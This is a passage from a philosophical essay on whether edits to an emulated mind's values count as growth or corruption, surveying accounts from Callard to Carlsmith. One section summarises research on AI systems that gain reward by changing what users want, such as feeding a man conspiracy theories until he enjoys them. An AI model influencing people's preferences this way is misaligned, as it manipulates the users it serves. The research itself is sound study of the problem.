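Getting from that judgement to the value raises a dilemma that Callard adapts from Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from the old ones, the woman is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to her. Callard answers by letting the later self set the standard. The student measures her present efforts against the opera lover she hopes to become, and tries to understand that person better. This reverses the usual picture of prior endorsement, because the earlier self takes part in the change as a learner and is in no position to judge the result.

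An instant edit would not be aspiration in this sense. If the student installed a love of opera overnight, she would skip the repeated attempts and gradual improvement in understanding that Callard treats as essential. She would have acquired the value the way one acquires an ulcer or an inheritance, to use Callard's comparison. Choosing the edit herself would not make it aspiration, which requires work over time rather than a single moment of choice.

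Some edits might still be part of an aspiration. Callard accepts that parents, teachers and lovers help people acquire values, so long as they assist the person's own effort and do not replace it. A capacity edit that sharpened the student's hearing might assist her in the same way, since she would still have to learn what to listen for. The speed at which an emulation runs should not matter either, since one that went through ten years of practice in an afternoon would still have done ten years of work.

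Chang allows for a quicker kind of transformation, in which the choice itself changes the person. In many other cases, a choice leads to an event that changes the person, as when somebody takes a pill that scrambles her brain. But a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone may become a different person by deciding to go. Chang thinks that by committing ourselves to an option we can create new reasons for it. This power must have limits, or a gangster could give himself a good reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps merely by deciding to.

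On Chang's view, transformation can be something a person does. A direct edit resembles the pill, because it comes after the choice and works whether or not the person has committed to anything. If the surgeon in version A first committed to being a calmer doctor, the edit may have helped her carry out a change she had already begun. If she only wanted a good night's sleep, then even though she pressed the button, the change in her values happened to her.

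Neither Callard's account nor Chang's guarantees that the new values will be good. A recruit to a violent sect may also look up to the person he hopes to become, struggle for years to see the world as his leaders do, and commit himself wholeheartedly. Both accounts explain how people can take part in changing their own values, which bears more on whether a change is legitimate than on whether it is moral growth.

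### When a disease changes the mind

Dementia can take away values that a person has held for decades, so families and care homes already have to choose between the values of an earlier self and those of the present one. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Andrew Franklin-Hall (2024) describes Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and is reasonably content in a care home. He walks around half-dressed, and the staff rarely give him privacy, because he doesn't seem to mind. His children know he used to consider propriety and privacy essential to his dignity.

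Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interests. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern what makes a life good, such as achieving something or living up to an ideal. Dworkin thought that once patients lose any sense of their lives as a whole, their earlier views should guide the people caring for them. On this view, if Mr Amato has reached that stage, his old idea of dignity still counts. Rebecca Dresser thinks that patients' interests depend on their current abilities. She calls it "nonsense" to claim that privacy and dignity affect the well-being of many patients with severe impairments.

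In her later work, Agnieszka Jaworska set a different threshold, giving the present self sole authority as long as the patient can still care about anything. Franklin-Hall shows that this has an odd consequence. Ms Bell once wanted certain heirlooms to stay in the family, and now enjoys giving them to her neighbours. On Jaworska's view, her old wish is irrelevant at 85 if she still cares about other things, but counts again if she no longer cares about anything by 88.

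Franklin-Hall proposes considering each lost value separately. He argues that an old value loses its authority if the person is answerable for dropping it, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. She must therefore still be able to understand and appreciate why she once held it. Don meant to stay a bachelor and is now a happy husband and father. His old outlook feels alien to him, but he can still see the appeal of a life without family duties, so he counts as having revised his values. Mr Amato may know what privacy is but be unable to feel any of his former concern for it. He never revised that value, so Franklin-Hall thinks it is still his. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark about such a patient that "the disease changed her mind".

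The patient's present concerns count as well. When they conflict with her earlier ones, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining her as she was before the illness, watching her present life with sympathy and knowing that she is about to live it, and asking what she would want. This allows for the possibility that she was too gloomy about life with dementia. Some people with dementia object to any such appeal to the past. Christine Bryden, who has lived with it for many years, writes that she finds meaning in the present moment. Franklin-Hall replies that caring about someone's former values need not mean neglecting her present ones.

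Franklin-Hall's proposal has a surprising result for emulations. The earlier self would keep a say after a capacity edit that destroyed the ability to appreciate an old value, but might not after a content edit that removed the value and left the mind able to reconsider it. Franklin-Hall discusses someone who forgets her whole past in an accident but can still weigh the reasons behind her former values. He thinks those values no longer bear on her interests, because she is answerable for what she values from then on. That conclusion is harder to accept when a stranger has deleted the value on purpose. Franklin-Hall leaves manipulation aside, so anyone extending his view to emulations would need to add a condition that rules out tampering.

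The calmer surgeon falls between Don and Mr Amato. She can explain what her distress was for, but because she now feels only a fraction of it, she may not fully appreciate why it mattered. Even if her old concern still has some authority, it may not have been better than her new one. Franklin-Hall asks what would be good for a person, but a value can be deeply a person's own and still be morally mistaken.

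### What a veto would block

A rule that every change of values needs the earlier self's agreement would stop the chess edit and the covert campaign for adoption. If the original self must approve every change, the rule would also stop the monthly cuts once they went further than the original surgeon would accept. But the nobleman who despised the peasants could use the same rule to keep himself from ever becoming compassionate.

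An earlier self will tend to approve of new values that she already half accepts and to veto those that would correct her most serious errors, even if her values are not bad. This is because, as Parfit points out, someone who expects to adopt a belief, and thinks she will be wiser by then, has in effect already changed her mind. If she still rejects the belief, she must think that adopting it would be a mistake. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity and foresees that in twenty years he will prefer security and status. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for him to give both outlooks equal weight now, and that he should act on the values he believes in. That does not make the young man right, and Parfit sees no general reason to assume that people grow either wiser or more foolish. He notes that many poets make worse and worse selections from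 their own work in successive editions.

A more permissive rule would let the earlier self approve a way of changing without knowing where it would lead. At the start of version B, the surgeon would probably have refused to give her patients' pain less weight, because she then thought she was weighing it correctly. Under a strict veto, nothing she later learned from her colleagues could have changed her values. But she would probably have agreed to argue the matter through and accept her own conclusion. The student who ended up despising the poor would have agreed to that too.

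## Can the judgements of the earlier and later selves be combined?

The earlier self can refuse an edit that would make the mind approve of the edit, but it also tends to refuse corrections of its own worst errors. The later self has lived with the change, but it judges the change by the values the change produced. Because the two selves err in different ways, consulting both seems sensible.

The earlier and later selves will often agree. A miser who has long wished to be generous edits himself and is glad afterwards. A patient teacher whom a faulty update makes short-tempered would have refused it beforehand, and she hates what it has done to her. These cases don't require a method of combining judgements, and two matching judgements are usually better evidence than one. Agreement still isn't proof, since the recruit to a violent sect and the zealot he becomes also agree.

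Cases where the selves disagree are harder. Sometimes only the earlier self approves, as when an emulation turns up her compassion, finds the suffering she now notices exhausting, and wishes she had left the setting alone. Sometimes only the later self approves, as with the man whose government manoeuvred him into adopting a child. Knowing which self approves isn't enough to tell whether the values improved. The emulation who regrets her compassion may well have better values than before. Only the later self approves both when a nobleman comes to care about the peasants he despised and when a demagogue teaches a kind man to despise them.

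### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes treating a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. Whichever self is in charge decides on behalf of the group. Each self has a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly it wants that outcome. The current self multiplies each utility by a weight, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. For two selves the total is

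w × (earlier self's utility) + (1 − w) × (later self's utility),

where w is the earlier self's share of the weight, between 0 and 1. If the outcomes are uncertain, Pettigrew uses only the current self's probabilities. All the selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if the current self makes its best estimate. A future self could complain if the current self simply imposed its own values.

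Suppose that an emulation is considering an edit. She now rates staying as she is at 10 and the edited life at 4. If she stays, her later self will have the same values and give the same ratings. If she goes ahead, her edited self will rate the edited life at 12. The totals are

staying: 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10

editing: 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w.

Editing wins only if w is below 0.25. Now suppose the edited self would rate its life at 30. The total for editing becomes 30 − 26w, and editing wins if w is below about 0.77. The edited life need not be any better in the second case, so an edit can win just by making the edited self want that life more.

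Pettigrew's own example has the same structure. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer, and she currently rates police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. Police training would teach her to value conformity, and she would then rate police work at 10. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police unless her present self has at least 5/7 of the weight. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training does change recruits' values in this way.

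Pettigrew recognises the danger and calls it the Stoic objection, after the advice to fit one's desires to the world. In one version, a person can either fight oppression or learn to like it. Suppose, with invented figures, that her past, present and future selves have equal weight and would all rate a slightly freer society at 4. Her past and present selves rate the existing society at 2. If she can train her future self to rate the existing society above 8, the average favours giving up the fight, which Pettigrew finds intolerable.

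He considers giving no weight to a self with impermissible values, such as one that has come to value the oppression. But this presupposes a standard for judging values, and anyone who had one could apply it directly to the edit. For less extreme cases, he suggests giving a self more weight the closer its values are to the current self's, counting only the values that bear on the choice. A self that rates the edit at 30 is further from the current self's 4 than one that rates it at 12, so it would count for less. This makes it harder to favour an edit only because the later self rates it very highly. It also makes it harder to favour an edit that would make the nobleman compassionate, because a much kinder self is as far from his current self as a much crueller one.

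The weights also leave a lot of room for choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew argues that a person owes some weight to future selves, who will live with her decision, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for her. He doesn't think these duties settle the exact weights. An emulation could therefore get either answer in the first example by choosing a weight slightly above or below 0.25.

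### One scale for two selves

The calculation also assumes that a 12 from the edited self means the same as a 12 from the unedited one. But utilities, like temperatures, can be stated on different scales. To measure a person's utilities, a researcher can assign any two numbers to her worst and best outcomes, then find which gamble between those two she considers exactly as good as each outcome in between. If the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, an outcome she finds exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst has a utility of 0.7. The researcher could equally have used −100 and 100, which would give the same outcome a utility of 40.

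The choice of scale can change the result when a decision involves two selves, though it makes no difference when there is only one. Multiplying all the edited self's utilities by 2.5 turns the 12 into a 30 and raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.77, although nobody's desires have changed.

One way to compare the selves' utilities is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture would become his 0 and raise the utility he assigns to other outcomes, such as eating a lemon ice cream. The economist John Harsanyi's approach relies on empathy. Someone who knows two people well compares being one of them in one situation with being the other in another. That may work for friends, but a person facing a transformative experience may be unable to empathise with the self it would produce.

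A third idea is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves, and use them to match one self's scale to the other's. The difficulty is that a complete description of any outcome includes Aneri's job, which she values differently after joining the police. She probably likes ice cream as much as she did before, but no complete outcome keeps its old value. Pettigrew proposes comparing differences in value instead. Aneri might judge that the value she places on one particular life in the police has risen by the same amount as the difference between how much her old self valued chocolate and vanilla. Two such judgements are enough to put both selves' values on one scale.

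Comparing how strongly the earlier and later selves care is a modest demand for someone whose values changed through training. When the change comes from an edit, though, she must either predict how strongly she will care or remember how strongly she used to, and the edit may have altered that memory. An emulation could restart a backup and question both selves, but neither would feel the other's desires. A threshold such as 0.25 is therefore much less precise than it looks.

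Even with a shared scale, the answer can depend on how finely the person describes the options. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may be introverted or extroverted. He expects to come to like whichever temperament he thinks she has and to strongly dislike the other. If he rates parenthood as a whole, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he considers introversion and extroversion separately, adopting scores 0, because some of his future selves will be wrong about Sophie and rate her true temperament very low. He proposes describing the options in enough detail to include everything any of his selves will ever care about. That seems close to impossible for a mind that might come to care about things no human has cared about.

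### When influence changes the reward

The same problem arises for AI systems that serve people while also changing what those people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model it formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, starting from a standard tool called a Markov decision process. In the standard version, a system takes actions that change the state of the world, and a reward function that never changes scores each result. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total score.

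Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as part of a cognitive state, θ, that can change. Each action can alter θ as well as the world, so different versions of the person may score the same event differently. The model also applies to an emulation that chooses its own edits, since an edit is an action that changes the mind evaluating it.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him some scores −100 by his original values, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores 100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur breaks even after two showings and is ahead after three. No policy is best by the standards of both the old Bob and the new one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a case where the influence seems desirable. They could describe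 a man being cured of a prejudice, for example, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone.

They compare eight objectives, each with a different rule about whose standards should count.

| Objective | What it rewards | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, by the standards the person has at that moment | It pays to turn people into someone easier to please |
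| Final reward | The whole history, by the standards the person ends up with | Any influence pays if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The whole history, by the standards the person started with | It tends to lock in the starting values, and can still invite influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The whole history, by the standards the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on improving that natural course, and can still invite influence |
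| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment by current standards, provided values develop just as they would have without the system | It forbids helpful influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step alone, by current standards | Influence with an immediate payoff, such as clickbait, still wins, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | The whole history, by one set of standards chosen as correct | Somebody must choose the standards, and pursuing them can still change the person's own |
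| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible version of the person rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Often only inaction qualifies |

Judging everything by the starting values can still give a reason to change them, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet, but once he becomes one he will hate the life. A system that judges by his starting values will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 at every step by his new standards.

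The problems with real-time reward get worse over longer periods. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where a person can switch irreversibly from one reward function to another, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the switch if it raises the average reward in the long run. An emulation might run for centuries, and if every moment counts equally, her objections on the day before an edit will weigh almost nothing against hundreds of years of contentment afterwards.

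ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") comes closest to requiring everybody's approval. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes. The test would be even stricter for an emulation, because software could reach an enormous range of states. If one of those states were a self that hated the proposed change, that self could veto it, even if it never came to exist.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that such caution makes the objective trivial, since doing nothing always satisfies it. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often harmless, and want to limit the form it takes. One limit is on inner conflict. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants up to abstract values, measure how much the layers disagree at each moment, and require the total disagreement over time to stay below some tolerance. Another limit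 is on regret. At the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with the path taken, judged by the preferences she has then.

A mind edited to care only about chess would do very well on both counts, because it has no other values for chess to conflict with and it regrets nothing. Kanwal and Tran also want value changes to be "epistemically grounded" and "bounded against manipulation", so these further requirements would have to rule out the chess edit. That would take an account of manipulation that doesn't depend on whether the changed person approves.

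Combining judgements makes more sense when the differences between them are noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They did this in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six of the cases repeated throughout. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved harder trade-offs. Some seemed to start considering fewer factors, while others seemed to vary at random.

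Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average or none of these, and conclude that the choice depends on why the answer changed. Averaging works well for changes caused by tiredness or inattention, as it does for repeated measurements of a table. But if the person learned something between the two answers, averaging mixes the better answer with the worse. The study also suggests that a single yes from an earlier self is weak evidence on a difficult question, since the same person might have said no a few days later. An emulation could restart the same backup many times, on different simulated days, to see how steady the backup's answer was.

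### The view that explains the other

In *Sources of the Self* (1989) and his essay *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that a change of outlook is a gain if the later view can explain where the earlier one went wrong and the earlier view can't do the same for the later one. The earlier view may have contained a contradiction or a confusion, or left out something important.

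Taylor takes a model from the history of physics. Followers of Aristotle struggled to explain why a projectile keeps moving after it leaves the thrower's hand. The physics that began with Galileo could explain both the motion and why the older theory had trouble with it, while the older theory could not similarly explain the new one's success. People could therefore see which theory was better without a neutral standard above both.

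He thinks personal change can work in the same way. In one of his examples, Joe doesn't know whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. When Joe realises that people can do both, his doubt disappears. He can trust his new view because he knows which confusion he has got rid of.

The test improves on counting approvals because it gives no weight to how strongly a self feels. The edited self that rates its life at 30 would have to say what its earlier self had misunderstood, and a mind that now cares only about chess might be unable to.

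A corrupted mind could still believe that it had passed. Bob can say that he used to trust the newspapers because they deceived him. But the old Bob could also explain the new Bob's views, since a system fed him conspiracy theories until he believed them. To judge between the two, we need to know which explanation is true, and Bob's confidence doesn't help us find out. An edit could also install a false explanation along with a new value. A mind that had lost its compassion might sincerely remember compassion as a kind of panic.

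A corrupted mind might even be right about what its earlier self got wrong. Suppose a young man is kind because he naively expects people to repay him. He discovers that they often don't, and becomes a swindler. He can correctly identify his earlier mistake, and his younger self would have no good reply. Taylor could answer that the swindler has missed something else, because kindness never depended on repayment. That seems right, but someone who understands kindness better than either the young man or the swindler has to point it out.

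An emulation could at least check an explanation by giving it to a backup of the earlier self. Joe's earlier self would probably recognise his confusion if he heard about it. A backup told that its compassion was panic might reply that it had been calm. A backup's rejection wouldn't always be decisive, since the nobleman, for example, may be too prejudiced to accept a correct account of his prejudice.

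### Ten acceptable steps

If the surgeon cuts her distress a little every month, each of her selves may approve the next cut even though the first would have refused the total reduction. Asking the later selves as well doesn't solve this. Suppose an emulation's concern for strangers starts at 100 on some scale. Each of her selves is willing to lose 8 points for a quieter life, and is glad afterwards that she did. After ten edits her concern is down to 20, although her original self would have refused to go below 60.

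In a gradual slide, the selves before and after each edit both approve of it, which is the best of the four combinations, yet the original self would be horrified by the result. Pettigrew's extra weight for similar selves doesn't help if each self decides only about the next edit, because the next self is always similar and so its approval counts for a lot. A veto for the original self would stop the slide, but it would also stop any gradual improvement that she would have refused at the start.

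The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people should not change themselves so much in the first place. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) sets out the case from Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) and replies to it. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves important abilities to a level within or just beyond the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. He argues that a radically enhanced person would find her former experiences and achievements boring, and that her memories of them would fade as they came to seem trivial. The enhancement would in effect kill off her earlier self. Agar also argues that people should judge radical enhancement by the values they have now, whatever their enhanced successors might think. He worries too that enhanced beings might treat ordinary people roughly as people now treat animals.

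Brennan replies that these losses come from making the change all at once. One generation could enhance itself moderately and get used to its new abilities before a later generation took another moderate step. Eventually people would have abilities that we would call radical, though nobody would have experienced a radical change. He requires each person's enhancements to have only moderate effects compared with her own baseline, which he measures from the age of two. Children would receive the accumulated enhancements of earlier generations before birth or in early childhood, when they have little identity to lose.

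The plan protects people by spreading the change over many lives. An emulation that took every step herself would undergo the whole change in one life, which would break Brennan's own condition. He also counts mind uploading as a clear case of radical enhancement, so she would already have broken the condition by becoming an emulation.

Brennan considers the objection that moderate steps might lead to an unexpected tipping point. He answers that long pauses between steps would let scientists watch for trouble, and that each generation could stop the process. This is a good safeguard against a loss of health or memory, which later generations would still recognise as a loss. It works less well against a loss of values, because each generation would judge the damage by the values it still had.

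He also asks how many moderate enhancements add up to a radical one, a version of the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. He answers that people can recognise obvious heaps without knowing exactly where heaps begin. That is a fair defence of the word "radical", but the emulation couldn't use it to decide whether to stop before her sixth edit or her ninth.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes limiting how fast a mind changes, without limiting how much it changes overall. In *When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?* (2012), he suggests that if a mind grows approximately smoothly, without sudden jumps, its sense of self will continue and it will roughly understand its own growth as it happens. He sketches a mathematical definition of smoothness as a direction for research. The idea is for people who want to keep growing without becoming something they can't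 understand.

This limit suits emulations better than Brennan's does, because one emulated mind could change a great deal. Speed is presumably measured relative to the mind's own thinking, so an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human could also change a thousand times faster. The limit would rule out an edit that instantly replaced all of a mind's concerns with chess.

It might not rule out the ten small edits. The emulation could understand every one, keep careful notes, and still lose most of her concern for strangers. But she would have a history she could explain to somebody else. Every few edits, she could restart her original self and go through the notes with her. If the original objected, that wouldn't prove the changes were bad, but it would give the emulation a reason to pause and consider them as a single change, which none of her selves had yet done.

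## Could a better-informed version of the mind be the judge?

An emulation who has edited herself to care less about strangers may go through her notes with her original self and still not settle whether the change was growth or corruption, because both lack relevant knowledge. The original has never lived with less concern for strangers, the emulation may misremember what her earlier concern was like, and both may be wrong about what strangers need. An idealised judge would know everything the two of them know and more, and would reason better than either. Its approval might be a test of growth that doesn't favour the values of either the original or the emulation.

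What that approval would mean depends on what makes one set of values better than another.

### What growth is growth towards

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, describes moral realism as the view that what is valuable "is valuable whether or not we happen to value it". On this view, a mind grows morally when its values get closer to the truth about what is valuable. An idealised judge is useful because it knows more and reasons better, which makes it more likely to be correct. But it could still be mistaken, and its approval doesn't make anything right.

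Other philosophers ground value in a person's own idealised attitudes. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls this idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after some procedure that improved her knowledge and reasoning. A realist could agree that she would value it, but would say she had noticed it was valuable all along. For the subjectivist, growth means coming closer to caring about whatever her idealised self would care about. A drawback of the view is that someone whose cruelty is consistent and well informed isn't making a mistake. Carlsmith accepts that the view implies this in at least some cases.

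The philosopher Philip Kitcher measures moral progress from where people start. Doctors made progress against smallpox without any picture of perfect health, and Kitcher thinks moral codes progress similarly, by solving problems that arise when people live together and fail to respond to each other's needs. An edit would count as growth if it solved such a problem without creating worse ones. But an edit can also stop the mind from noticing a problem, so the edited mind shouldn't judge whether the problem is gone. Kitcher gives that job to a conversation among everyone affected, which for the surgeon would include her patients. He wants the participants to be well informed and to take each other's interests seriously, so his account also involves idealised judges, though many rather than one.

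### Why present values are suspect

Evolutionary debunking arguments are a reason to doubt that a mind's current values are roughly right and need only small corrections. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains these arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she believes it only because of a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true (one species does grow there), but she no longer has any grounds for it.

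According to the debunkers, natural selection did to our values roughly what the pill did to her. It favoured dispositions that helped our ancestors leave descendants, such as caring far more about one's own children than about strangers. We have no obvious reason to expect those dispositions to match the moral truth. Joyce and Sharon Street apply the argument to moral values in general. Others apply it selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, think it undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everybody.

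An emulation inherits an evolved brain's values, so the argument weakens the surgeon's case for treating hers as the correct starting point. It doesn't support any particular replacement, and an edit made for convenience is no better connected to moral truth than evolution was. A selective argument can at least suggest a direction. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, the surgeon has some reason to welcome an edit that made her less selfish. Dale and Saad point out that the most sweeping version leaves us unable even to guess which values are correct. Any rule for choosing new values would rest on a value judgement, and the argument has already undermined our value judgements. They also note that it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

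Street draws a different lesson and rejects realism. If moral facts depend on people's attitudes, evolution shaped the facts when it shaped the attitudes, so there is no independent truth that the attitudes could fail to match. Likewise, we don't think the history of table manners shows that our beliefs about etiquette are false. Her answer removes the worry that evolution led us away from the moral truth, but a mind then needs a procedure for improving its present attitudes, and it has to trust that procedure a great deal.

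### An adviser who knows everything

The best-known procedure comes from a 1986 paper by Peter Railton. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

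Railton asks what the adviser would want if it were about to take Lonnie's place. The adviser could want something quite different for itself. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 explain why in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because it would already know them.

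Surgeon-Plus would know how well the surgeon would sleep after each possible edit and what would happen to every patient. It would say whether it would want her distress turned down if it were about to become her again. It is a better source than either surgeon alone. But Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, and he treats moral rightness separately. A swindler's better-informed self might just advise him to swindle less conspicuously. To test for moral growth, we would have to ask Surgeon-Plus what the surgeon should value, including her patients' interests. A realist would still want to know whether its answer was correct.

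Railton admits two difficulties in his notes. The first is that giving someone unlimited knowledge may disturb the desires we hoped to measure. The second concerns his suggestion that we can work out what the adviser would want by adding one belief at a time, as when we predict that Lonnie would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do to him. This works only if the order in which the beliefs are added doesn't affect the final result, which he calls a big "if".

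Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, is less demanding. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and revises whichever she trusts less, until they fit together. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't keep all three opinions, and reflection may show him which one to drop.

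People can do this, which is an advantage over consulting Lonnie-Plus, but the result depends on the judgements they start with. The anxious surgeon would begin with strong convictions about particular patients in pain, and the calm surgeon with weaker ones. Each could reach a stable set of views, and the two sets might differ. The method is good at finding contradictions, but an edit can weaken a whole group of judgements without creating any.

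### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligent machine that wouldn't make its programmers' moral opinions permanent. The machine would first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", taking into account how people would influence each other as they matured together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

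Much of the essay concerns one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A and his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The example relies on both Fred's wishes about his own desires and how those wishes would develop over years.

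Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust such a forecast. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard the wish would be to explain to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

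Yudkowsky would trust our distant future selves more when they object to something than when they recommend it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that they would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Before finishing the essay, he decided that rules like this might not belong in the machine's starting design, because they could make an early mistake too hard to undo.

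He also considers letting someone from the present inspect the final result and accept or reject it. The inspector would catch some disasters but might also block real progress. He suggests that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. An emulation would have the same problem if she asked last January's backup to approve her idealised judge's verdict.

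### One judge, many lives

If the surgeon consulted a fully informed judge, the judge would have to compare the life she would lead after the edit with the one she would lead without it, and with many other possible lives. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that no judge could do this properly, and calls the approach "unworkable".

Sobel starts from the claim that people can evaluate some lives only by living them. The judge might live them one after another and remember each. But a judge who remembers thirty years of working in operating theatres can't then experience a sheltered life as a sheltered person does. Earlier lives will affect how it experiences later ones, so a different order might produce a different verdict. Alternatively, the judge could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. It would then look back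 on those lives from a point of view quite unlike the ones it had while living them. Sobel adds that suddenly recovering so many memories might drive the judge mad.

Two more of his objections apply even to a judge that has survived all this. Its outlook would keep changing, so its advice at one time might conflict with its advice a year later, and we would have to choose between them or find a way to combine them. It might also be so used to better lives that it thought the ordinary person would be better off dead, just as someone might think she would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage.

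In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, the writer Gwern finds that much of the argument depends on assuming that the judge must never make a mistake. The argument is weaker without that assumption, because people compare possible careers and marriages with imperfect knowledge and are sometimes right. A judge that couldn't rank two good lives precisely could still see that a life of caring only about chess is worse than either.

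A commenter on Muehlhauser and crazy88's essay argues that living a life doesn't always help a person judge it. Someone addicted to heroin knows what addiction is like and may think heroin is an excellent idea, but most of us wouldn't take that as a reason to try it. This seems right, but to discount the addict's opinion we need a view about which experiences inform people and which distort their judgement. Two people who disagreed about the calm surgeon would probably disagree about which experiences distort judgement too.

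Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's paper, illustrates her objection to a better-informed judge with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness. Most people must already be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. In Rosati's view, a judge able to appreciate both would have to change its sensibilities so completely from one to the other that it would have no personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin replies that she shows only that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments don't affect a more modest judge, who knows only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing.

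Rosati also doubts that the judge would have any authority. A woman without empathy may not care what a more empathetic version of her would want, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order the dessert that a chocolate-loving double would choose. Similarly, a mind that has edited out its empathy might have no interest in the opinion of its idealised judge, however good that judge is. A realist can say that the mind is wrong to ignore the judge, but this is harder to defend on a theory that ties the mind's good to what it cares about.

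### Choosing how to idealise

Carlsmith's main objection is that there are many ways to improve a mind, they may lead to different values, and somebody has to choose among them. This objection would remain even if a judge could hold every life in mind at once.

If a program's values were written in one line of code, such as "maximise paperclips", an engineer could increase its knowledge and leave that line alone. Carlsmith assumes that human brains have no such line, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, and copying a brain into software wouldn't untangle them. So we can't tell the engineer to improve the mind while keeping its values fixed, because the improvement was meant to determine what those values are.

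Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too must decide whether a fully informed version of herself has read it. After reading it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but beforehand she might just as well call it brainwashing. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that are probably not conscious, and it can't explain their appeal to him. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He doesn't know whether it has discovered something precious or gone mad.

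He considers three ways of choosing a procedure. One is to base the choice on the facts, by giving the mind all the information there is. This would correct simple errors, such as devotion to a pet that is really an unconscious robot. But a person with more facts may still not know how to settle a conflict between two things she values for their own sake, and the order in which she learned the facts might affect her conclusion.

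Another way is to use whatever procedure for reflection she favours now. But she may be torn between several. Even if she isn't, her opinions about how to reflect would be exempt from the criticism that applies to all her other opinions. Some people would choose a procedure that excluded unwelcome facts from the start.

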